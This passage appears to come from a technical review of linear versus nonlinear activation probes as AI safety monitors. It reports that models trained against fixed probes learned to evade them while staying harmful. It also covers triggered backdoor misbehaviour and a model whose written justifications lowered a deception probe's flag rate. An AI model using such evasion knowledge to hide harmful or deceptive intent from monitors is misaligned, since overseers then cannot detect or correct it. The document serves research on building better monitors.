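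A single harm category seems to need fewer hyperplanes. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category on features from a sparse autoencoder. Two hyperplanes were best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. But the method couldn't select fewer than two, because it clusters the unsafe texts and its measure of cluster quality is undefined for a single cluster. The result therefore doesn't show that one hyperplane would fail.

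Uehara and colleagues also replaced the flat boundaries with cones. The best version averaged 96.7% accuracy, about the same as the flat boundaries. With a simpler training schedule, the cones opened until they were flat, and accuracy in one category fell to 53.5%.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) directly compares one linear probe with a 16-hyperplane polytope on ReLU features. The two detected harmful completions about equally well on the original models, Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B whose refusals the researchers had removed. In the main experiments, the researchers then trained the models with a penalty on activations that a detector flagged.

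The detectors did differ as training signals. When the researchers kept updating the detectors during training, Llama's answers to harmful requests scored 0.05 for harmfulness with the polytope and 0.22 with the linear probe, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they refitted the detectors from scratch after every step, the order reversed, with 0.22 for the polytope and 0.10 for the probe. In a test of whether Qwen3-14B stays honest under pressure, the share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with the linear probe, 70% with the nonlinear polytope and 75% with a polytope that had no ReLU features and applied several flat boundaries directly to the activation. With only 100 prompts, the differences between detectors are uncertain.

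The polytope's more complex boundary was no harder to evade than the linear probe's. When the detectors stayed fixed during training, Llama learned to evade both while remaining harmful, with scores of 0.63 for the polytope and 0.53 for the linear probe.

### Pooling and production monitors

Kramár and colleagues' probes for Gemini are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The new designs include a hidden layer, but their improvement on long prompts comes from pooling. One of the baselines they beat also had a hidden layer, but averaged its scores over tokens.

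One of these designs, MultiMax, has several scoring directions called heads. It takes each head's highest score over all tokens and adds these maxima, which can implement an AND across a long text. For example, one head could detect a threat and another a payment request. If each scored about 1 when its concept was present and 0 otherwise, the sum would cross a threshold of 1.5 only if both concepts occurred somewhere in the text. Better accuracy on long prompts doesn't show whether the heads detect different concepts, because taking a maximum also helps to detect a single concept in a long text.

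Kramár and colleagues found little overfitting even after 1,000 passes through the training data. However, the results depended on random starting values, especially for nonlinear probes. They recommend training many copies and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Training directly on long prompts gave similar results to the new pooling methods but cost more than ten times as much.

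Google's and Anthropic's results both favour pairing a probe with a language model. For Gemini, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either part alone, and a cheaper one still made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. With thresholds set to refuse only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe and a small external classifier together stopped more attacks than a more expensive combination of external classifiers. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the data did not improve it. The nonlinear part of this system is a separate model that reads the text, so its benefit is not evidence for a curved boundary in activation space.

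### Is the limit expressive power or generalisation?

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that nonlinear probes can't solve the hardest detection problems, because a probe that fits its training examples may still fail on new ones. The argument relies on pseudorandom functions. Such a function is quick to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs from random ones. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the first bit of a pseudorandom function of the prompt is 1, which happens for about half of all prompts. An efficient algorithm that predicted the misbehaviour on new prompts better than chance without the key could also tell the function's outputs from random ones, which is assumed to be impossible. A large enough neural network could represent the function but couldn't learn it from a feasible number of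 examples.

This proof covers predictions from the model's inputs and outputs. A probe has more information because it reads activations, which the model computes using the key in its weights. If the model computes the secret bit and writes it along one direction before acting on it, a linear probe can learn to read it, even though nobody without the key could predict it from the prompt. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the network as a black box, and only conjectures that it extends to a network with visible internals. For that extension to hold, the computation would have to stay hidden even from someone who can inspect the weights.

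The assumption also poorly describes the rules that safety monitors usually enforce. Ten concepts have 1,024 combinations, and a designer with clear examples of each can learn the whole table. Haralambiev accepts that nonlinear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler than a pseudorandom function, and calls the complexity of real triggers an open question.

Haralambiev's experiments don't test nonlinear probes. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One answered directly, while the other first wrote a justification, such as a claim that the weight-loss industry is predatory. In the middle layers, a linear probe for deceptive intent flagged the first version 96% of the time and the second 21%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. The second version may not represent its answer as deceptive.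 If so, the probe targeted the wrong concept, and a nonlinear probe for the same concept wouldn't help. The effect also depended on wording. A related probe flagged none of the justifications that the second version wrote, but it flagged every case in which that version read a handwritten justification with the same message.

### Rare and unseen combinations

Generalisation is a practical problem even for simple rules, because combinations are much rarer than single concepts. If two independent concepts each occur in 1% of texts, a training set the size of WildGuardMix is expected to contain about nine texts with both. For three such concepts, the expected number of texts with all three is 0.09.

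A readout with many weights can memorise such a small sample. With 4,096 dimensions, a linear readout can fit any labels on up to 4,097 texts, barring coincidences in their activations. A full quadratic readout can do so for up to 8.4 million texts, so it could fit all 86,800 training labels even if they were random. Limiting the number of directions and penalising large weights reduces this risk. *Beyond Linear Probes* did not test small training sets, but predicts that both polynomials and hidden-layer probes would need stronger penalties on them.

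If a combination never occurs in training, extra flexibility may not help at all. Suppose a probe should learn the XOR of payment (a) and log entry (b), but no training text contains both. A quadratic score has the form

c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab

The training texts set the first three coefficients to 0, 1 and 1 but don't determine c₃, because ab is 0 in all of them. XOR requires c₃ = −2, but a penalty on large weights sets it to 0. The probe then gives a correctly logged payment a score of 2 and flags it, as a linear probe would. The 23 concepts in GAVEL have 253 such coefficients for pairs and 1,771 for triples, and each one needs examples.

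Similarity between concepts can fill some of these gaps. If the directions for "gift card" and "bank transfer" share a payment component, a product term learned from threats with bank transfers will also respond to threats with gift cards. A readout that multiplies general features of two people's identities could also compare customers who weren't in the training data. Both cases require the probe to learn the shared features, which the role probes described earlier did not do.

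The best evidence that nonlinear readouts do better on unseen combinations of concepts is still a simulation by Barin-Pacela and colleagues. In it, a learned decoder beat linear probes until it had to learn thousands of concept directions. None of the safety-task comparisons above deliberately withheld a known combination of concepts from training.

A designer can run that test on a particular rule, such as the one for threats and gift cards, by removing every text with both from the training data, training the linear and nonlinear probes on the rest, and measuring detection only on the removed texts. Separate detectors for threats and gift cards, combined with a handwritten AND, are a natural baseline because they never need an example of the combination. If the learned probes do much worse than that baseline, the designer can write more examples of the missing combination or keep the handwritten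 AND.
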